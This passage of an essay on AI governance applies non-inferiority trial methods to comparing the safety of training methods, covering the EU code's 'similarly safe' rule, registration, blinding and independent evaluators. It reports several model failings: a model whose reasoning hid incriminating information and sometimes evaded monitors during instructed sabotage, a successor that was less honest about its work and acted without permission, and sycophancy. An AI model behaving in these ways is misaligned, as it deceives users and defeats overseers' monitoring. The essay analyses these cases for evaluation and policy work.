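The rule has no numerical margin, and its benchmarks chiefly measure what a model can do. Methods A and B start from the same base model, so the resulting models would probably get similar scores on a test of biological knowledge. Those scores would meet the benchmark condition whether the model trained with B complied with 2.3% or 23% of harmful requests.

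The condition about known differences would have to exclude a much less safe B, but a developer who hasn't measured harmful compliance may not know of any difference. Other parts of the code reduce this problem by requiring developers to test how well their safeguards work, including against attacks. A developer who follows the whole code would probably notice a harmful compliance rate of 23%, but might miss a loss of 1 or 2 percentage points because the code does not specify how precise the tests must be.

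The EU condition about known differences reverses the burden of proof of a non-inferiority trial, because the model qualifies if the developer has no reason to think it is riskier. But Samwald and colleagues also require "a sufficiently wide safety margin" for measurement errors and missing information. Unlike a non-inferiority margin, this margin makes the test harder to pass.

The safety margin would be very demanding if applied strictly. Suppose two models each answer 60% of 200 dangerous-knowledge questions correctly. If the two sets of answers are treated as independent, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −10 to +10 points, so the new model could be considerably more capable. To rule out an increase of 2 points with 90% power, the developer would need about 12,600 questions, too many for a light-weight benchmark. A smaller model that scores 45% passes easily, because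 the upper end of its interval is about 5 points below zero.

The limits on which models can serve as a reference offer some protection against biocreep. A reference model must either have been on the market before the code was published or have completed the full assessment, with a report to the AI Office. The developer must also know enough about the model's design and safeguards, and have no reason to think its risks are unacceptable. If a reference model no longer qualifies, the developer has six months to find another or complete the checks it skipped.

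It is less clear whether a model that used the exemptions can become the reference for the next one. On a strict reading it cannot, because it has not completed every part of the assessment. On a looser reading, an assessment is complete once the developer has done everything the code requires of that model. Under this reading, each model could serve as the reference for its successor, and a series of "negligible" increases could add up. The AI Office could prevent this by requiring every comparison to include a model assessed without exemptions.

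One of the code's recitals, which explain its aims, comes closer to the case for method B. It states that if a developer demonstrates "equal or superior" safety by more efficient means, others should consider adopting them. This would cover a cheaper training method that is just as safe, but not obviously one that is slightly less safe, even if the loss is within a margin set in advance.

### How developers use the rule

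The 2025 text still appears to be in force. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, it will be reviewed at least every two years, so the first review is due by July 2027. The AI Office may issue guidance before then. A numerical definition of "negligible" would be a useful addition.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which describes how the company meets the code, relies on the rule. OpenAI decides every six months whether to update the safety reports for its most capable models, and considers an update unnecessary if a model is similarly safe or safer. The framework doesn't define a negligible difference. The code doesn't require a published summary for a qualifying model, so outsiders may never see the comparison.

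The same framework treats uncertainty more strictly when a model is measured against a fixed limit. OpenAI has treated some models as having reached a dangerous level of capability because it could not rule out that they had, even without direct evidence. A non-inferiority trial sets the same burden of proof, but for a comparison instead of a fixed limit.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has written a template for companies that follow the code. The template, *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), allows lighter tests for a qualifying model but requires full assessments for any risk on which the model does not qualify. The developer must also watch for unexpected behaviour and reconsider its judgement when new information appears.

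In July 2026, the code's signatories discussed "marginal-risk" clauses, which some developers might use to justify more capable models because competitors have released potentially unsafe ones, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*. The AI Office said that developers should use such clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with safeguards. Using one would be like replacing the incumbent in a trial with a worse comparator. If a competitor's model complied with 10% of harmful requests, B could comply with 9% and still count as an improvement.

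### OpenAI's response to two regressions

Developers routinely compare new models with old ones before a release, but a decline does not always stop it. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra was harder to jailbreak than GPT-5.6 Sol, better at staying within authorised tasks and less likely to take destructive actions on a computer. But Astra's written reasoning was less useful for monitoring. The model had more control over what it wrote and was less likely to reveal incriminating information. When told to carry out certain kinds of sabotage, it could sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors.

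OpenAI released Astra anyway. It pointed out that the evidence came largely from tests that instructed the model to avoid detection, and that Astra was less likely than Sol to break safety and security rules overall. It also began monitoring all external use in which the model operates software tools, which takes significant computing power. That may be a reasonable response, but the overview gives no limit on how large such a decline may be.

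The decline also makes one of the reported improvements harder to interpret. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol. If the monitor relied partly on the models' written reasoning, and caught 80% of Sol's misbehaviour but only 40% of Astra's, Astra would receive half as many flags even if both models misbehaved equally often. OpenAI's other alignment tests also favoured Astra, so the improvement may be real, but the flags alone do not establish it.

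Less than four weeks later, OpenAI cancelled the release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reported that the model was more capable than the company's earlier ones but worse than its predecessor in two ways. It was less honest with users about what it had and hadn't done, and it continued tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when this might be unsafe.

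Those findings are relative, but OpenAI's public statements suggest that its standard was absolute. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, told Zeff that the model was not reliable enough to release safely. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, quotes the company describing a bar that the model failed to reach. OpenAI had also tightened its alignment thresholds that summer, after a security incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face. The release of GPT-6 Astra shows that a decline in one respect did not automatically block a model.

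OpenAI does not appear to have published the bar or the model's scores, so it may also have used a relative rule. Because the two kinds of standard can lead to different decisions, a developer who publishes both should also say which one takes precedence.

### Pre-agreed changes to medical devices

The FDA can settle the standard before a company develops an update. Since 2022, US law has allowed it to approve a "predetermined change control plan" together with a medical device. The company can then make the changes the plan describes without applying for permission each time. These plans are a later version of the idea behind the proposal that Feng and colleagues studied.

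The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) describes a three-part plan for devices that use AI. The company lists the changes it intends to make, explains how it will develop and test each one, and assesses their benefits and risks. The testing section includes performance criteria, and if an update fails them, the company should record the failure and not release the update.

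The law also limits gradual decline. Many devices reach the US market because they are substantially equivalent to an existing device. If that existing device has a change plan, a company must compare its new device with the version the FDA originally authorised, not one updated under the plan.

An AI developer could write a similar plan for replacing A with B, naming the base model, the requests, the grader and the 1-point margin. If a regulator approved the plan before the trial, the developer could switch methods as soon as B passed. This would work best for limited changes, such as retraining with more examples. A new training method can change a general-purpose model in ways nobody thought to list, so the developer would still need broader tests before release.

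### Registering the plan

A developer can register its plan with an outside body before it sees any results, even without a regulator's approval. The plan should contain the estimand, the margin, the number of training runs and requests, the grader, the analysis and the rule for the positive control. It should also state what will happen if B fails.

Medical trials offer some evidence that registration matters. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined large trials that a US government institute funded to test drugs and supplements for heart disease. Before 2000, when researchers did not have to declare their main outcome publicly in advance, 17 of 30 trials found a significant benefit. After 2000, only 2 of 25 did. Other things changed over those years, so registration may not explain the whole difference.

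The developer has to register every trial before it starts and report its result, including trials it abandons. Otherwise, a developer who runs five independent trials of a method exactly at the margin and reports only the best has a 12% chance of passing it.

Companies may object that a public plan would reveal a new training method to competitors. They could publish a cryptographic hash of the plan, which is a short code calculated from the document's contents that changes if anyone edits the document. When they later release the plan, readers can check that it matches the hash. Companies can keep the test requests secret in the same way. A hash only proves that a particular document existed, so an outside body should also hold a list of all the trials.

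*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) gathers 33 guidelines from medicine, psychology, economics and software engineering. They apply to experiments that randomly give some people access to an AI system and measure the effect on them. A trial of A and B compares models instead, but has many of the same weak points, such as choices about prompts and settings that researchers can make after seeing the data. The guidelines recommend fixing the model version and planning the analysis in advance.

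They also set a stricter threshold for new causal claims, a p-value below 0.005 instead of the usual 0.05. For a non-inferiority trial, the equivalent is a 99.5% confidence interval. With the same data, the upper end of the interval for A and B would move from 0.87 to 1.11 points, and B would fail at a margin of 1 point. If the two methods are equally safe at 2%, the developer would need about 6,600 requests per arm instead of 4,120 for 90% power. Where requests are cheap, this adds little to the cost of the trial, and the stricter threshold makes a method exactly at the margin much less likely to pass by luck.

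### Blinding graders and analysts

Graders who know which answers came from the new method may judge them more favourably. *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes* (Hróbjartsson et al., 2012) compared blinded and unblinded assessors in each of 21 trials. For outcomes that required judgement, the unblinded assessors exaggerated the treatment's effect, measured as an odds ratio, by 36% on average.

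A much smaller bias could affect the result for A and B. Suppose 60 of B's answers are borderline and a blinded grader would call 36 of them harmful. If a grader who hopes B will succeed calls only 24 harmful, B's measured rate falls by 0.24 points. The upper end of the interval then drops from 0.87 to about 0.61, so B would also pass at a margin of 0.7.

Removing the labels may not be enough to blind graders, because training methods leave recognisable traces. A model trained with safe-completions tends to offer a partial answer where an older model refuses, so graders may soon learn which is which. The developer can ask graders to guess the source of each answer. If they often guess correctly, the blinding has failed, and the plan should call for checks such as a second review by people with no stake in the outcome. Rewriting the answers to hide their style is risky, because it could also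 remove harmful details.

The analysts should be blinded too. They can call the arms X and Y until they have decided which answers to exclude, how to handle technical errors and which disputed grades to change. An analyst who knows which arm is which might look for grading errors only in B's failures. Developers have little reason to leave blinding out, because it takes almost no work when software prepares the answers.

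### Reporting every run

A developer can produce a misleading result from unaltered data by leaving out the less favourable training runs. If the run-to-run standard deviation is 0.5 points, as assumed earlier, the safest of five runs of B will on average have a harmful compliance rate of about 1.7%. If the developer compares it with the average run of A, B will look 0.3 points safer than A when it is really 0.3 points less safe.

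A claim about the method therefore has to be based on all five runs, and a registered list of random seeds lets readers check for missing runs. Crashed runs also need an explanation, because a method that often fails to produce a usable model may cost more than it appears to.

The developer should also publish the analysis code, and the individual grades if they can be released safely. The 2026 guidelines cite research that found non-trivial coding errors in about a quarter of articles in fields that require authors to share data and code. An error such as counting unanswered requests as safe could make B pass, and an outside reader could find it in the code within minutes.

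The EU code requires developers to give the AI Office at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and more on request. Five samples can reveal an absurd test, but they help little in checking a small difference in failure rates. If a model fails on 2% of requests, five random answers will contain no failures about 90% of the time.

### Sponsor bias and independent evaluators

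Trials paid for by the company that makes a treatment usually reach results that suit the company. *Head-to-head randomized trials are mostly industry sponsored and almost always favor the industry sponsor* (Flacco et al., 2015) examined 319 published trials that compared active treatments. Of the 57 industry-funded non-inferiority or equivalence trials, 55 (96.5%) had favourable results. Across all the trials, the odds of a favourable result were 2.8 times as high with industry funding as without it, after adjusting for other factors.

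The 96.5% success rate could arise without misconduct. If every treatment were exactly as good as its comparator and every trial had 90% power, about 51 of the 57 trials should succeed, and there would be about a 7% chance of at least 55 successes. Companies also tend to test treatments that looked good in earlier studies. But a sponsor can improve its chances by choosing a generous margin, a weak comparator or an insensitive test, and unfavourable trials may go unpublished. Industry-funded trials were more often registered than others, so registration alone doesn't solve the problem.

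AI developers have even more control over the comparison than drug companies do. They train both models and often write the requests, choose the grader and decide when to publish. An independent evaluator could take over the parts that leave most room for bias:

1. The developer trains the models and sends them to the evaluator under neutral labels.
2. The evaluator tests them on its own secret requests, together with a positive control.
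3. The evaluator grades the answers and calculates the confidence interval.
4. The developer receives the result, and the evaluator publishes it whether or not B passed.

The EU code contains some useful protections. Under the code, outside evaluators should have relevant expertise, enough time and, where appropriate, access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. That version could serve as the untreated arm. Developers should not store or analyse the evaluators' inputs and outputs without permission. When outside researchers test a model after its release, the developer normally cannot delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days.

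The similarly-safe rule exempts a model from the outside evaluation when the developer concludes that it is no riskier than its reference. This makes sense for a much weaker model. But an independent check is most valuable when the two models are close, because small choices in the test can change the conclusion. A better rule would require an outside check of the comparison itself before granting the exemption.

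An independent evaluator may still depend on the developer for money or future work. The developer could pay into a common fund and let another body assign the evaluator. The evaluator also needs secure systems, particularly for models with few safeguards. Under the EU code, a developer that searches early but cannot find a qualified evaluator can go ahead without one, but must account for the extra uncertainty.

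Even if testing is independent, the question of who should choose the margin remains. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, praised OpenAI's caution over GPT-6.1 Astra but argued that a private company should not be responsible for such decisions. The argument is strongest for harms to people who do not use the model, such as victims of fraud. A regulator could set the margins for severe harms and let developers set the margins for mild harms, as long as developers publish theirs.

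### What the safeguards cost

Most of these steps are cheap compared with training a large model. The costs in the table are rough judgements, not measurements.

| Step | What it prevents | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Registering the plan | choosing the margin or outcome to fit the result | some staff time and less freedom to change course |
| Blinding graders and analysts | kinder treatment of the new method | very little |
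| Reporting every run | presenting a lucky run as typical | publishing unfavourable results |
| Repeating the training | mistaking one good model for a good method | computing power |
| Using an outside evaluator | tests and grades that suit the developer | several weeks and access to confidential models |

The outside evaluation causes the longest delay. The EU code suggests that 20 business days are enough for most risks and testing methods. In the earlier example, B caused 3,000 more harmful answers a day than A but 60,000 fewer needless refusals. Waiting four weeks would prevent about 84,000 harmful answers and leave users with about 1.7 million more needless refusals. Whether the wait is worthwhile depends on the kind of harm. The developer could run a registered trial itself and have an outsider check a sample if the harmful answers are insults, but it should wait for the outside evaluation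 if they involve fraud or biological weapons.

An evaluator with a stock of unused requests and permanent access to new models could probably finish a routine comparison in days, which would matter to a company that releases several models a year. The evaluator would need more time when B behaves in an unfamiliar way. The developer should not be able to end the trial early to meet a launch date.

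Waiting for the full trial can also be more dangerous than releasing B early. If criminals discover an attack that defeats A and B resists it, the developer should be able to release B before the full trial, after running a short test on the most severe harms and limiting who can use B. The developer can then run the full trial within a fixed period, and keep A ready to restore if B proves less safe in other respects. OpenAI restored the earlier version of GPT-4o within days of noticing the sycophancy, but restoring a model cannot undo harm that has already happened.
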